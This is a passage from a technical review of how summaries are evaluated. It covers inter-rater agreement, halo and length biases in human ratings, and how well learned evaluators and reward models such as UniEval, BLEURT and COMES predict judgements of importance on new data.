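| Comprehensibility | 93% | 0.49 |
| Repetition | 97% | 0.87 |
| Grammar | 89% | 0.35 |
| Attribution | 73% | 0.47 |
| Main ideas | 68% | 0.40 |
| Conciseness | 72% | 0.41 |

Grammar shows why the correction matters. Most summaries were grammatical, so raters would often have agreed by chance, and 89% agreement gives the lowest alpha in the table. For main ideas, the raw agreement is the lowest of all. It ranged from 61% in English to 73% in Russian. (The alpha of 0.40 is a little higher than the 0.36 in the example, perhaps because "Unsure" is a third possible answer, which makes chance agreement rarer.)

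The raters probably had different views of what the main ideas were, or of how much of them a summary had to include to earn a "Yes". Carelessness is unlikely to explain their disagreement, because they did this work full-time, first had to do well on practice summaries with known answers, and almost always agreed about repetition.

If each summary has a correct answer and each rater independently gives it with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.68, the agreement rate for main ideas, when p is 0.8. Under this simple model, one main-ideas label in five is wrong, compared with about one in 65 for repetition. Most SEAHORSE summaries have only one rating, so these errors go into the training data.

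For SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues had five crowd workers and three experts rate every summary under the same instructions. All the experts had written research papers or a thesis on summarisation. Each group agreed moderately within itself, with an alpha across the four qualities of 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts. But the correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to 0, so the crowd workers apparently agreed about something other than what the experts were judging. One reference summary, about the footballer Radamel Falcao, ended with an invitation to click for more Manchester United news. Crowd workers gave it 4.4 for relevance and experts gave it 2.3.

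The experts then rechecked the scores on which they differed most, this time seeing each other's scores, and alpha rose to 0.71. They probably corrected some mistakes, but they may also have moved towards each other's scores, a risk that Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge. Even after this round, the experts disagreed most about relevance and coherence.

Stiennon and colleagues managed their labellers more carefully because labellers in an earlier project had liked summaries that copied from the source and had often disagreed with the researchers. They trained the new labellers on comparisons the researchers had judged themselves, answered questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed the worst performers. Labellers also wrote down what they understood each summary to mean before they read the post, which helped expose ambiguous wording.

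When the same mid-sized model had written both summaries, labellers agreed with researchers in 77% of comparisons (±2 percentage points), and researchers agreed with one another in 73% (±4). Labellers therefore agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. The training succeeded in that respect, but chance agreement would be 50%. If each answer is equally common, 73% agreement corresponds to an alpha of 0.46, not far above the figure for main ideas in SEAHORSE. The 77% also comes from labellers who kept their jobs partly by agreeing with the researchers. It is good evidence that the researchers passed on their standard, but it does not measure how much of that standard concerned content.

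Raters agree more when they judge one fact at a time. In REALSumm, alpha was 0.66, but this was after Bhandari and colleagues removed the workers who disagreed most often with the majority, which tends to raise alpha. In RoSE, a collection of unit judgements by Liu and colleagues, alpha was 0.76. Judging single facts still takes some interpretation. For the football summary, workers marked "progressed in the competition" as present and "reached semi-finals" as absent, although the summary mentioned neither.

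### Liking a summary without reading the source

Liu and colleagues also collected broader ratings, from 1 to 5, on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Crowd workers scored how much they liked a summary without seeing the article, how well it covered the article's salient information, and how similar its content was to the reference. As the near-perfect correlation between the first two already suggests, workers may have answered the coverage question largely according to which summaries they liked. The agreement figures point the same way:

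| Task | Alpha | Correlation with length across systems |
|---|---|---|
| Liking, article unseen | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Coverage of the article | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Similarity to the reference | 0.27 | −0.55 |

Workers agreed more about which summaries they liked than about which ones covered the article. In a small follow-up, Liu and colleagues looked at four workers who had each rated about 20 examples. On average, a worker's coverage scores had a correlation of 0.40 with their own liking scores, but only 0.19 with other workers' coverage scores. Workers who were generous to every summary of an article would not produce these correlations, because they compare summaries of the same article.

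The pattern also affected the systems' rankings. GPT-3, a general-purpose language model not specially trained on these articles, scored 3.72 for liking and 3.76 for coverage, the best of four systems on both. The human references scored 2.85 and 2.94, lower than any of the systems. But GPT-3 came last when workers instead compared each system's summaries with the references.

Workers' coverage scores matched their own preferences better than they matched other people's coverage scores. This result comes from only four people, but it is the most direct evidence that a coverage rating can reflect something other than coverage. Two points partly defend the ratings, though neither explains this result. Longer summaries in this data did contain more of the reference's facts, so some preference for length is reasonable. The references are also poor in places, as the Falcao example shows, so raters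 may have been right to prefer something else.

### Halo effects

Fabbri and colleagues suspected a halo effect in their crowd ratings, in which a general impression of something influences how people judge its separate qualities. Crowd workers tended to give a summary similar ratings on all four qualities, even when the experts saw clear differences. For example, one summary contained the phrase "camera camera camera" but no factual errors. Experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency with the source, while crowd workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2.

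Good qualities can really occur together, so similar scores do not prove a halo effect. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of Summarization Evaluation across Languages*, Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021) asked crowd workers how much of one text's information also appeared in another. Depending on the order of the texts, the answer measured either coverage (how much of the reference was in the summary) or focus (how much of the summary was in the reference). Workers did not know which text was which, so they could hardly confuse the two qualities. Coverage and focus still correlated at 0.58 to 0.89 in the eight languages studied.

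An experiment can distinguish between the two explanations. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers check news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error. Some texts were mismatched: a model had produced them for a different input. These deserved low relevance ratings but were no more likely to contain false statements, and workers had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. Workers still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched texts.

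In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. Crowd workers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the text was assertive. A separate group's ratings of overall quality correlated with perceived assertiveness at 0.68. This correlation alone does not show that a confident tone raises the score, since better texts may also seem more confident.

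It is less clear how far this applies to importance. Assertiveness had no significant effect on the relevance errors that workers reported, but relevance in this study meant staying on topic, and none of the ten error types covered leaving out something important. The confident tone that makes raters miss false statements might also make them miss omissions, which are harder to notice because a rater has to remember what the source contained, but Hosking and colleagues did not test this.

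They also estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the input lowered it much less. An omission could have just as little effect on a single rating of quality, even if every rater would call it serious when asked.

### Whether one score can explain the choices

The pairwise loss assumes that the difference between two summaries' scores determines how often people prefer one to the other, which may not be true. If two summaries are almost identical but one omits the bridge's closure, nearly everyone should pick the other. If they differ in content, length and style, the choice may be partly a matter of taste, even when the gap in overall quality is the same.

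Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for this pattern in votes between chatbots and then in the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released. They added a multiplier, k, for each kind of pair:

P(a ≻ b) = σ(k · (uₐ − u_b))

Here uₐ and u_b are the qualities of the two summaries. Bakshi and colleagues set k to 1 for pairs with one human and one machine summary. If k is higher for another kind of pair, choices between those summaries are more one-sided than the scores imply. The model also allows for differences in how consistent labellers are, and for a general tendency to favour the summary shown first.

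Among chatbots, votes between versions of the same model had a k of 1.37 relative to votes between unrelated models. For summaries, Bakshi and colleagues analysed 177,467 comparisons, including many that Stiennon and colleagues had collected for evaluation rather than training. Pairs of summaries from the same model had a k of 1.17 (95% interval 1.08 to 1.24), which raises a predicted preference of 70% to 73%.

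Even this small effect did not hold up well, and Bakshi and colleagues call the test inconclusive. In the training comparisons alone, k was 1.02, with an interval that included 1. If similarity made choices more one-sided, k should rise as two summaries become more alike, but among pairs of machine summaries it fell. Labellers also reported less confidence about pairs from the same model than the estimated gap in quality predicted. When the researchers added known effects to simulated choices, their method's estimates were off by up to about half the size of the effect they had found.

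There is therefore no firm evidence that a single score per summary misrepresents these choices. This is mildly reassuring for reward models, but it doesn't show that the scores reflect how important the content is. If every labeller valued ten extra words as much as one important fact, a single score could fit their choices perfectly, and an evaluator that learned it would reward padding.

### What better protocols can fix

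Much of the disagreement is random error, and taking the majority choice of several raters reduces it. When Stiennon and colleagues did this with three labellers, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. That is close to the 78% expected if labellers and researchers were equally accurate and made independent mistakes. On the same assumption, a majority of three SEAHORSE raters would be right about main ideas 90% of the time, compared with 80% for one rater.

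Averaging several labellers' judgments costs money that could buy labels for more summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues usually chose to label more summaries. Filtering out noisy labels did not help their reward model, which became less accurate without labellers' low-confidence choices and did not improve without the labellers who agreed least with others.

More data also helps when people compare whole systems. Liu and colleagues estimated that, for two systems whose ROUGE-1 scores differ by one or two points, unit judgements would detect a difference about 20% of the time with 100 articles and about 50% of the time with 500.

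Neither remedy removes a preference that raters share. Suppose that in most pairs each rater picks the summary with better content 80% of the time, but only 40% of the time when the worse summary is longer. A majority vote of five raters would then pick the better summary 94% of the time in most pairs, but only 32% of the time when the worse one is longer. Voting makes the labels more consistent, but it also makes the preference for length easier for an evaluator to learn.

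Better instructions and training can reduce a preference that raters share if the people who write them have noticed it. Hosking and colleagues recommend selecting trained and motivated raters and combining their answers carefully. Discussion can also greatly increase agreement. Stiennon's researchers agreed on roughly 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. We can't tell from these figures whether the researchers worked out what was important or just developed a common habit.

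Protocols based on content units do more to separate content from style, because a worker who checks whether a summary mentions a particular fact has little reason to consider how pleasant the text is. Whoever wrote the reference summary then decides what is important. Koto and colleagues accept this, arguing that ratings based on the source have tended to be poor and that different summaries of one document vary little in content. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Nenkova and colleagues' finding that pyramid scores shifted greatly when they changed the single reference. Even with a reference, workers did not always agree closely. Koto and colleagues correlated one worker's coverage scores with the average of the others' and found correlations ranging from 0.46 in English to 0.83 in German.

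Even where agreement is high, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the judgements need not be correct, and their units carry no weights.

Some disagreement is also legitimate. If importance depends on what a reader already knows, as Peyrard argues, two careful raters with different knowledge can both be right. A resident who has heard about the bridge closure may most want to know how long the repairs will take, while a visitor needs to hear about the closure first. Averaging their ratings measures each fact's importance to a mix of readers that depends on whom the researchers hired. To separate such differences from mistakes, researchers would need to tell raters who the summary is for and what that reader already knows. None of the questions in these four collections specifies either.

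## Agreement with ratings on familiar data

People's ratings of importance are noisy and partly reflect other preferences, but a learned evaluator should at least be able to predict them. The easiest test uses summaries much like those the evaluator learned from, written by similar systems about similar articles. Failure would count against the evaluator, but success alone would not show that it judges importance.

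### How closely evaluators match the ratings

UniEval's training examples and the SummEval ratings are both based on CNN/DailyMail. Zhong and colleagues compared UniEval's scores with the experts' ratings at the summary level. For relevance, the version of UniEval that covers all four qualities had a Spearman correlation of 0.426 with the ratings, compared with 0.326 for ROUGE-1 and 0.356 for BARTScore, which relies on the probability that a language model assigns to a text.

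UniEval's lead over ROUGE-1 was much larger for the other three qualities than for relevance. The correlation rose from 0.167 to 0.575 for coherence, from 0.115 to 0.449 for fluency, and from 0.160 to 0.446 for consistency with the source. ROUGE has an advantage on relevance because it compares the summary with a reference, whose writer had already selected the content, but relevance is also the quality closest to importance.

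Böhm and colleagues report a larger gain for their reward model, which had a correlation of 0.505 with the overall quality ratings, compared with 0.290 for ROUGE-1, although only ROUGE had access to the reference. The 0.505 is an average from five-fold cross-validation, which tests a model on each of five parts of the data after training it on the other four. They defined a good summary as one with an average rating of at least 0.5 (on a scale from −1 to 1) that also ranked in the top two of the five for its article. Of the summaries that the reward model marked as good, 56% met this definition, compared with 39% for ROUGE-1.

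This is a real improvement in predicting what people like, but the ratings were for overall quality, so it may not reflect better judgment of content. The training and test data also came from the same four systems and the same kind of human reference. A model can do well on such data by learning the traits of each source, such as frequent repetition in one of them.

Google trained six evaluators on the *SEAHORSE* ratings, one for each question. Each is a version of mT5, a multilingual language model with 13 billion parameters. Given the article and the summary, it predicts whether the rater answered "Yes". The test articles were new, but the summaries came from the same nine sources as in training. The table compares the results with the agreement among raters.

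| Question | Evaluator's correlation with ratings (Pearson) | Alpha between raters | Approximate ceiling (√alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Repetition | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Grammar | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Attribution | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Main ideas | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Conciseness | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

The last column estimates the best result any evaluator could achieve. It assumes that each answer is a view all raters share plus an independent error. Two raters' answers then correlate at about alpha, and each rater's answers correlate with the shared view at about the square root of alpha. An evaluator whose scores matched the shared view exactly would therefore reach 0.63 on main ideas, and the actual one reached 0.50.

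Most of the gap between main ideas and repetition thus comes from the raters. The evaluator for repetition reached 92% of its ceiling, and the same percentage on main ideas would give a correlation of only 0.58. By this standard the main-ideas evaluator is fairly good. It scores a summary that a rater approved higher than one that a rater rejected about 80% of the time. ROUGE-L between the summary and the article, a crude measure of copying, had a correlation of 0.03 with the same ratings.

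However, the shared view includes any preference common to the raters, such as one for longer summaries, and learning that preference also brings an evaluator closer to the ceiling.

### When a relevance score follows coherence

Testing an evaluator against several ratings shows more clearly what it measures. Zhong and colleagues trained four versions of UniEval, each on examples for a single quality, and compared each with every expert rating. The table also includes ROUGE-1 and the relevance version of CTC, an earlier evaluator that scores how well the information in two texts aligns. All figures are summary-level Spearman correlations.

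| Evaluator | Coherence ratings | Consistency ratings | Fluency ratings | Relevance ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval, coherence only | 0.546 | 0.337 | 0.324 | 0.418 |
| UniEval, consistency only | 0.176 | 0.472 | 0.366 | 0.176 |
| UniEval, fluency only | 0.324 | 0.276 | 0.433 | 0.236 |
| UniEval, relevance only | 0.543 | 0.324 | 0.340 | 0.463 |
| CTC, relevance | 0.402 | 0.366 | 0.299 | 0.428 |
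| ROUGE-1 | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.326 |

A measure of importance should normally agree with relevance ratings more than with any others. When a summary is coherent but trivial, like the history of the bridge, or reports the closure in disjointed sentences, the measure should follow the relevance rating. Overall, the relevance version of UniEval correlates more with coherence ratings (0.543) than with relevance ratings (0.463).

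The relevance version predicts relevance better than the other three versions do. But the coherence version, which was not designed to judge relevance and never receives a reference, comes close at 0.418, about 90% of the relevance version's agreement.

One possible explanation is that the experts' ratings of coherence and relevance are correlated. Zhong and colleagues print a summary about the footballer Harry Kane that mentions an award nomination, a release from the awards ceremony and a new animation with little connection between them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experts gave it 0 for coherence and 0.33 for relevance, and UniEval gave it 0.04 and 0.28. All four scores are low, so the example cannot show which quality UniEval detected.

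*A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) cites such correlations as one reason a metric can match the ratings for a quality without measuring it. In *Re-Examining Summarization Evaluation across Multiple Quality Criteria*, Ernst, Shapira and colleagues (2023) challenge the usual test on similar grounds. They found that the metrics that seemed best for certain qualities did not perform well on them.

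A correlation between coherence and relevance ratings would explain why a true measure of relevance also agrees with the coherence ratings, but not why it agrees with them more. That could happen if the relevance ratings contained much more random error. The share of variation that is not error would have to be about 38% larger for the coherence ratings if coherence and relevance were the same quality, because (0.543 ÷ 0.463)² is 1.38, and larger still if they were different qualities. This seems unlikely, since the experts disagreed most on coherence and relevance.

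A rough calculation can also remove the part of the agreement that coherence accounts for. The partial correlation estimates how well an evaluator predicts relevance among summaries with equal coherence ratings:

r = (r_R − ρ · r_C) ÷ √((1 − r_C²)(1 − ρ²))

Here r_R and r_C are the evaluator's correlations with the relevance and coherence ratings, and ρ is the correlation between the two ratings. If ρ is 0.5, the remaining correlation is 0.26 for the relevance version of UniEval, 0.28 for ROUGE-1 and 0.29 for CTC. If ρ is 0.7, the figures are 0.14, 0.30 and 0.22. In both cases, UniEval's lead over ROUGE-1 disappears.

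The calculation is only approximate because the published correlations are averages over articles. It may also remove too much. If experts find a summary incoherent because it omits the main point, the calculation counts some of the effect of importance as coherence. Still, the simplest interpretation is that UniEval predicts relevance ratings better than ROUGE-1 mainly because it recognises coherent summaries. This is plausible because the training rules for coherence and relevance are nearly identical.

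A higher correlation with human scores does not always mean a better evaluator. Vasilyev and Bohannon (2020), in *Is human scoring the best criteria for summary evaluation?*, argue that scoring a summary is a different activity from using one. They found that a dubious change to an automatic evaluator, making it imitate human scorers, could raise its correlation with human scores.

### Few systems and wide intervals

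In their resampling study, Deutsch and colleagues analysed a version of SummEval with ratings for only 16 systems. For ROUGE-2, the 95% confidence interval for the system-level Kendall correlation with relevance ran from −0.09 to 0.84. ROUGE-2 might therefore put between 9% and 54% of system pairs in the wrong order. With the 58 systems of TAC 2008, the interval was narrower, from 0.49 to 0.74.

Adding more systems would help more than adding more articles. Deutsch and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals from half the systems and articles, then checked how often these contained the correlation in the other half. When they resampled only the articles, the intervals contained it in just 58% to 70% of trials, depending on the dataset. When they resampled only the systems, this rose to 76% to 81%. The choice of systems was therefore the larger source of uncertainty, and a study that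 treats its systems as fixed will overstate how far its result applies to other systems.

This study included one learned evaluator, S³. It was significantly better than most other metrics on REALSumm, but it did not consistently beat ROUGE on SummEval or TAC 2008. The difference may come from the labels, since REALSumm records which facts a summary contains. It may also come from the choice of summaries. Those in REALSumm cover a wide range of metric scores, while those in SummEval are a random sample and probably harder to tell apart.

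UniEval's correlations are at the summary level, where the intervals are narrower. With 16 summaries per article, a Spearman correlation varies by about 0.2 from article to article by chance, so an average over 100 articles has a standard error of about 0.02. The difference between 0.543 and 0.546 is therefore within sampling error. The difference between 0.463 and 0.543 is probably not due to the choice of articles, but a different set of 16 systems could still change it.

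Part of the uncertainty is easy to remove. A metric can score every article in the test set, but researchers usually average its scores over only the hundred or so articles that people have rated. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) used all 11,490 CNN/DailyMail test articles instead, which narrowed the confidence intervals by an average of 51% on SummEval and 16% on REALSumm. The human ratings still limit precision, because system rankings based on two random samples of them had a Kendall correlation of about 0.80 to 0.85 at most.

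### Agreement that comes from weak summaries

The correlation also depends on how much the summaries differ in quality. SEAHORSE deliberately includes some very weak systems to capture many types of error. The weakest is a small version of mT5 that Google stopped training after 250 steps. Raters found 71% of its summaries comprehensible and said 19% captured the main ideas. For the best system, a version of Google's PaLM model trained on the same summarisation data, the figures were 98% and 71%.

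An evaluator could exploit these differences without comparing a summary with its article. Suppose it could only recognise which source wrote a summary, and always predicted that source's average for main ideas. Six of the nine sources were not limited to English. If these six contributed equal numbers of summaries, their averages would have a variance of 0.036 and the individual labels a variance of 0.249. The evaluator's correlation with the labels would be √(0.036 ÷ 0.249) = 0.38, not far below the trained evaluator's 0.50. Without the two small mT5 models, the correlation would be only 0.11.

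The trained evaluator could match ratings of main ideas fairly well just by detecting broken grammar and repetition, though it may do much more than this. Its correlation within each system would be more informative, because this shortcut would no longer work.

Very good summaries, like very bad ones, can raise a metric's correlation with human ratings. *SQuALITY* (2022), a collection of summaries of long documents, reports that automatic metrics have substantial positive correlations with overall quality when human and machine summaries are taken together, and attributes this to the metrics scoring the human summaries higher. *Less is More for Long Document Summary Evaluation by LLMs* (2023) recalculated a correlation between ROUGE-1 and human scores for summaries from this collection and found that it was 0.6 with the human-written summaries and −0.33 without them.

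Researchers rarely compare systems that differ so obviously. Deutsch and colleagues (2022) surveyed recent papers and found that the average reported improvement on CNN/DailyMail was 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. Among pairs of systems within 0.5 points of each other, ROUGE-1's Kendall correlation with human judgements was 0.08 on SummEval and 0.00 on REALSumm, compared with 0.45 and 0.73 over all pairs. BERTScore's correlation on SummEval fell from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 in the closest fifth. Few pairs are this close, so the exact figures are uncertain. None of the metrics tested had been trained on ratings of summaries.

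S³ provides more direct evidence about learned evaluators. On the 2008 and 2009 TAC data, its Kendall correlation with pyramid scores was slightly higher than that of ROUGE-2 (0.477 against 0.451). But most of those summaries were mediocre by later standards. In *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, Peyrard (2019) therefore used a search program to create summaries with high scores on each of five metrics, including S³, and kept those that beat LexRank, a standard baseline summariser, on at least one metric.

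On the original TAC summaries, S³ and ROUGE-2 had a Kendall correlation of 0.744 with each other. On the new, high-scoring summaries, S³'s correlation was 0.096 with ROUGE-2 and −0.200 with ROUGE-L. Two metrics that rank summaries in nearly unrelated orders cannot both be right, so S³'s small lead on the original data is weak evidence of which one to trust on better summaries. Nobody had rated the new summaries, so the experiment could not show which metric was right.

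Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, dispute that disagreement between metrics is specific to good summaries. They divided each article's range of scores into thirds and found that metrics disagreed in all three. On TAC, the Kendall correlation between BERTScore and ROUGE-2 was 0.66 over the whole range, but 0.24 in the lowest third, 0.38 in the middle and 0.33 in the highest. They suggest that summaries with similar scores are hard to rank, whether they are good or bad.

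Peyrard had considered and rejected this explanation because the high-scoring summaries covered 38% of the full range of scores, slightly more than the 35% covered by the original TAC summaries. However, the selection method may also have lowered the correlations. Peyrard kept a summary that scored poorly on ROUGE-2 only if it did well on another metric, which can make even unrelated metrics appear to disagree.

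On either account, a correlation measured over a wide range of quality overstates how well an evaluator can choose between similar summaries. This matters particularly for reward models, which often have to compare drafts from a single summariser. Böhm and colleagues draw a related distinction between evaluation metrics, which should rank summaries at every level of quality, and rewards, which mainly need to separate the best summaries from the mediocre and bad ones. Their count of correctly identified good summaries suits a reward's purpose better than a correlation does, and by that count 44% of the reward model's choices were still wrong.

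## Tests on new systems, domains and languages

Developers want learned evaluators so that they can score summaries nobody has rated, often from a summariser that did not exist when the ratings were collected. The quality of the summaries, the question people would be asked about them, the kind of text and the language may also have changed since then.

A change of summariser, rating method, domain or language can break a correlation that the evaluator relies on. Suppose an evaluator has learned from weak summaries of news articles that a coherent summary usually includes the main point. If new summarisers all write coherently, coherence no longer helps to tell their summaries apart. If raters count facts instead of grading quality, coherence does not affect their scores. The evaluator may also have learned that the main point comes at the top of an article, but the minutes of a council meeting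 may record the decision to close a bridge on the last page. If the minutes are in Turkish, the evaluator may miss the decision altogether.

An evaluator's agreement with people can also fall for reasons that have little to do with importance, such as summaries that are closer in quality or raters who are less consistent. A drop is easier to interpret when researchers also report how well people agree with each other about the same summaries, or how well an untrained metric does.

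### Better summaries

Sellam and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that an evaluator trained on ratings from 2015 might fail to tell the best systems of 2019 apart. They simulated this problem for BLEURT with translations from the 2017 WMT competition, each with 15 human scores. Low-rated translations tended to go into the training set and high-rated ones into the test set, and a "skew factor" controlled how strongly. At the highest setting, 3.0, only 11.9% of the 5,344 training examples remained, and BLEURT learned from incorrect translations but had to rank excellent ones.

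As the test translations got better, every metric, including the untrained ones, agreed less with human judgments. Part of the drop therefore comes from the test itself, because ranking good translations is harder than separating good from bad. Skewing the training data lowered BLEURT's agreement further, especially without the warm-up on synthetic data. Without it, BLEURT did worse than BERTScore at a skew of 1.0 and worse than BLEU from 1.5 upwards. With the warm-up, it fell behind them only at 3.0.

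The warm-up may have helped BLEURT by training it to predict BERTScore, among other signals. When Sellam and colleagues tried the signals one by one, BERTScore was among those that improved the results, while BLEU and ROUGE made them worse. An evaluator that can imitate BERTScore should not perform far below it, even if it learns little from the human ratings. But imitating BERTScore would not preserve any judgement of importance, since Deutsch and Roth found that little of a BERTScore comes from phrases that state the same fact. The experiment also can't separate the effect of poor examples from that of having fewer examples.

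Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on summaries from an improved summariser. They trained the summariser to earn high scores from a reward model, then had labellers compare pairs of its summaries. The table shows how often each evaluator chose the same summary as a labeller, with standard errors in brackets. It also includes results for the original summariser and for news articles.

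| Agreement with a labeller | Reddit, original summariser | Reddit, improved summariser | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 70.8% (2.6) | 60.4% (5.9) | 66.9% (4.3) |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 69.7% (1.1) | 62.3% (2.1) | 66.5% (1.3) |
| Reward model, 1.3 billion parameters | 67.5% (1.1) | 57.4% (2.0) | 64.8% (1.4) |
| ROUGE | 56.9% (0.6) | 49.9% (2.1) | 55.2% (1.4) |
| Choosing the longer summary | 56.9% (0.6) | 55.8% (2.2) | 62.4% (1.4) |

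The larger reward model agreed with the labellers about seven percentage points less often on the improved summaries, but the labellers also agreed less with each other, so the comparisons were probably harder. To adjust for this, we can assume, as with the SEAHORSE raters, that every pair has a right answer and that people make mistakes independently. An evaluator that is right with probability q and a labeller who is right with probability p then agree on a fraction qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) of pairs.

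Under these assumptions, the larger reward model judged 81% of the original pairs correctly and 77% of the improved ones. The smaller one dropped from 77% to 66%, and ROUGE from 61% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The estimates for the improved summaries are rough, because if the labellers' true agreement is one standard error higher or lower than measured, the 77% becomes 72% or 91%. Still, the larger reward model apparently kept most of its accuracy on the improved summaries.

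The reward model had already been trained on some summaries of this kind, since its training data included about 8,700 comparisons in which both summaries came from earlier summarisers trained in the same way. But the improved summariser had learned to maximise a reward model's score, which can expose weaknesses that other new summaries would not. The labels also record overall preference, so the result does not show whether the evaluator still judged content as well.

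Untrained metrics that do well on older systems can also do poorly on newer ones. On the TAC data, the best metrics were MoverScore, a relative of BERTScore, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between summary and reference. Bhandari and colleagues tested both on 11 newer systems that extract sentences from CNN/DailyMail articles, and their Pearson correlations with human scores were only about 0.1. Across all 25 newer systems, ROUGE-2 did best. The new data also used different articles and fewer references, so the change in results may not be due only to better systems.

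Today's summarisers are far stronger than any of these. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human reference summaries with those of five language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three crowd workers rated each summary without knowing who or what had written it. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 for coherence. The human summaries were also shorter relative to their sources and followed the order of the source less closely.

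This combination would be difficult for an evaluator that relies on surface features. In the SummEval data, UniEval's relevance score followed the experts' coherence ratings more closely than their relevance ratings, though it still predicted relevance fairly well. Among these newer summaries, an evaluator that rewarded coherence or length could easily favour the less informative ones. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues did not test this prediction, because they used only prompted language models as judges, not evaluators trained on ratings.

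In *References Matter* (2025), raters scored summaries of 48 documents from different genres on SummEval's four qualities, and typically rated those by language models above those by human writers. Rankings again varied by quality, with GPT-4o rated highest among the language models for consistency with the source but lowest for coherence and relevance. The paper also reports that automatic metrics correlate less well with human ratings when language models wrote the summaries.

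The best evidence that a trained evaluator stays accurate as summaries improve therefore still dates from 2020, and it covers only one improvement, from one model's summaries to its successor's. The newer ratings would allow a harder test because they include summaries that are well written but less informative.

### A new rating question

Researchers have collected several kinds of human judgement on CNN/DailyMail summaries, so an evaluator trained on one kind can be tested on another without changing the type of article. If the evaluator's relevance score reflects content, it should also predict which systems include more of the facts in a reference summary.

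Krubiński and Pecina (2022) ran this test in *From COMET to COMES*. They started from COMET, an evaluator trained on ratings of translations. COMET uses a pretrained multilingual language model to turn the source, the candidate and a reference into separate vectors, and a small network combines these into one score. A reference-free version uses only the source and the candidate. COMES has the same design but produces four scores, one for each quality rated in SummEval.

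SummEval covers 100 articles and 17 systems, with three expert ratings per summary. Krubiński and Pecina divided the articles into ten groups of ten. They trained COMES on eight groups, used the ninth to decide when to stop training, and scored the tenth, then repeated this until every article had been in the test group. Each article had 11 references, and they used every combination of reference and expert rating, so each round had 80 × 11 × 17 × 3 = 44,880 training examples but only 1,360 different summaries.

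On articles it had not been trained on, COMES reached a system-level Kendall correlation of 0.72 for relevance. With 17 systems, that corresponds to 117 of 136 pairs in the right order if there are no ties. When Krubiński and Pecina trained and tested it on the same articles, the correlation rose to 0.93, or 131 pairs. This suggests that COMES can memorise ratings, which doesn't help it on new articles.

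However, the groups separate articles but not systems, so COMES trained on summaries from all 17 systems in every round. It could have learned to recognise which system wrote a summary and predict that system's average rating, a shortcut also open to the SEAHORSE evaluators. Done perfectly, this would put all 136 pairs of systems in the right order. Some of the 117 pairs COMES ordered correctly may come from this shortcut, although COMET, which had no ratings of summaries to learn from, already ordered 114 correctly.

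A stricter test would leave whole systems out of training. Sellam and colleagues tried both methods on short descriptions that nine systems generated from structured data. Without the warm-up, BLEURT needed about a third of the data to beat the untrained metrics on most tasks. It still did worse than those metrics on ratings of meaning when the test systems were new to it.

The next table shows how well the relevance output of COMES matched other ratings, with and without earlier training on translation ratings. All values are system-level Kendall correlations. In each cell, the first number is for the version that uses a reference and the second is for the one that doesn't. The last column gives the best result for any form of ROUGE that Krubiński and Pecina list.

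| Human judgements | COMET (translation ratings only) | COMES (SummEval ratings only) | COMES (both) | Best ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval relevance, new articles | 0.68 / 0.54 | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.72 / 0.69 | 0.41 |
| REALSumm content units | 0.46 / 0.75 | 0.48 / 0.49 | 0.41 / 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Coverage of news articles | 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.75 / 0.67 | 0.35 / 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Coverage of Reddit posts | 0.76 / 0.58 | 0.63 / 0.56 | 0.71 / 0.59 | 0.64 |

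(The two sets of coverage ratings come from Stiennon and colleagues.)

Training on SummEval's relevance ratings clearly helped to predict those ratings, but elsewhere it helped little or not at all and often made results worse. The reference-free version shows this best, because the first and third columns compare the same design before and after further training on summaries. Its correlation with content units fell from 0.75 to 0.46, and with news coverage from 0.90 to 0.47. Krubiński and Pecina suggest that the version trained on both sources may have overfitted to SummEval.

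The content-unit row is the most relevant to importance, although REALSumm's units are unweighted. REALSumm has 25 systems, which form 300 pairs of systems. ROUGE-2 recall ordered about 278 of these pairs correctly, compared with about 222 for the relevance output of COMES, which had a correlation of 0.48. No version of COMES or COMET beat ROUGE-2.

ROUGE had an advantage here because REALSumm's annotators counted facts from the same reference summary that ROUGE uses, so both methods give higher scores to summaries that include more of that reference. But COMES could use the reference too, and its relevance score did no better with it than without it. The COMES output trained to predict consistency with the source followed the content units more closely than the relevance output did, both with a reference (0.56 against 0.48) and without one (0.59 against 0.49). If the relevance output had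 learned to recognise important content, it should have done better than the consistency output.

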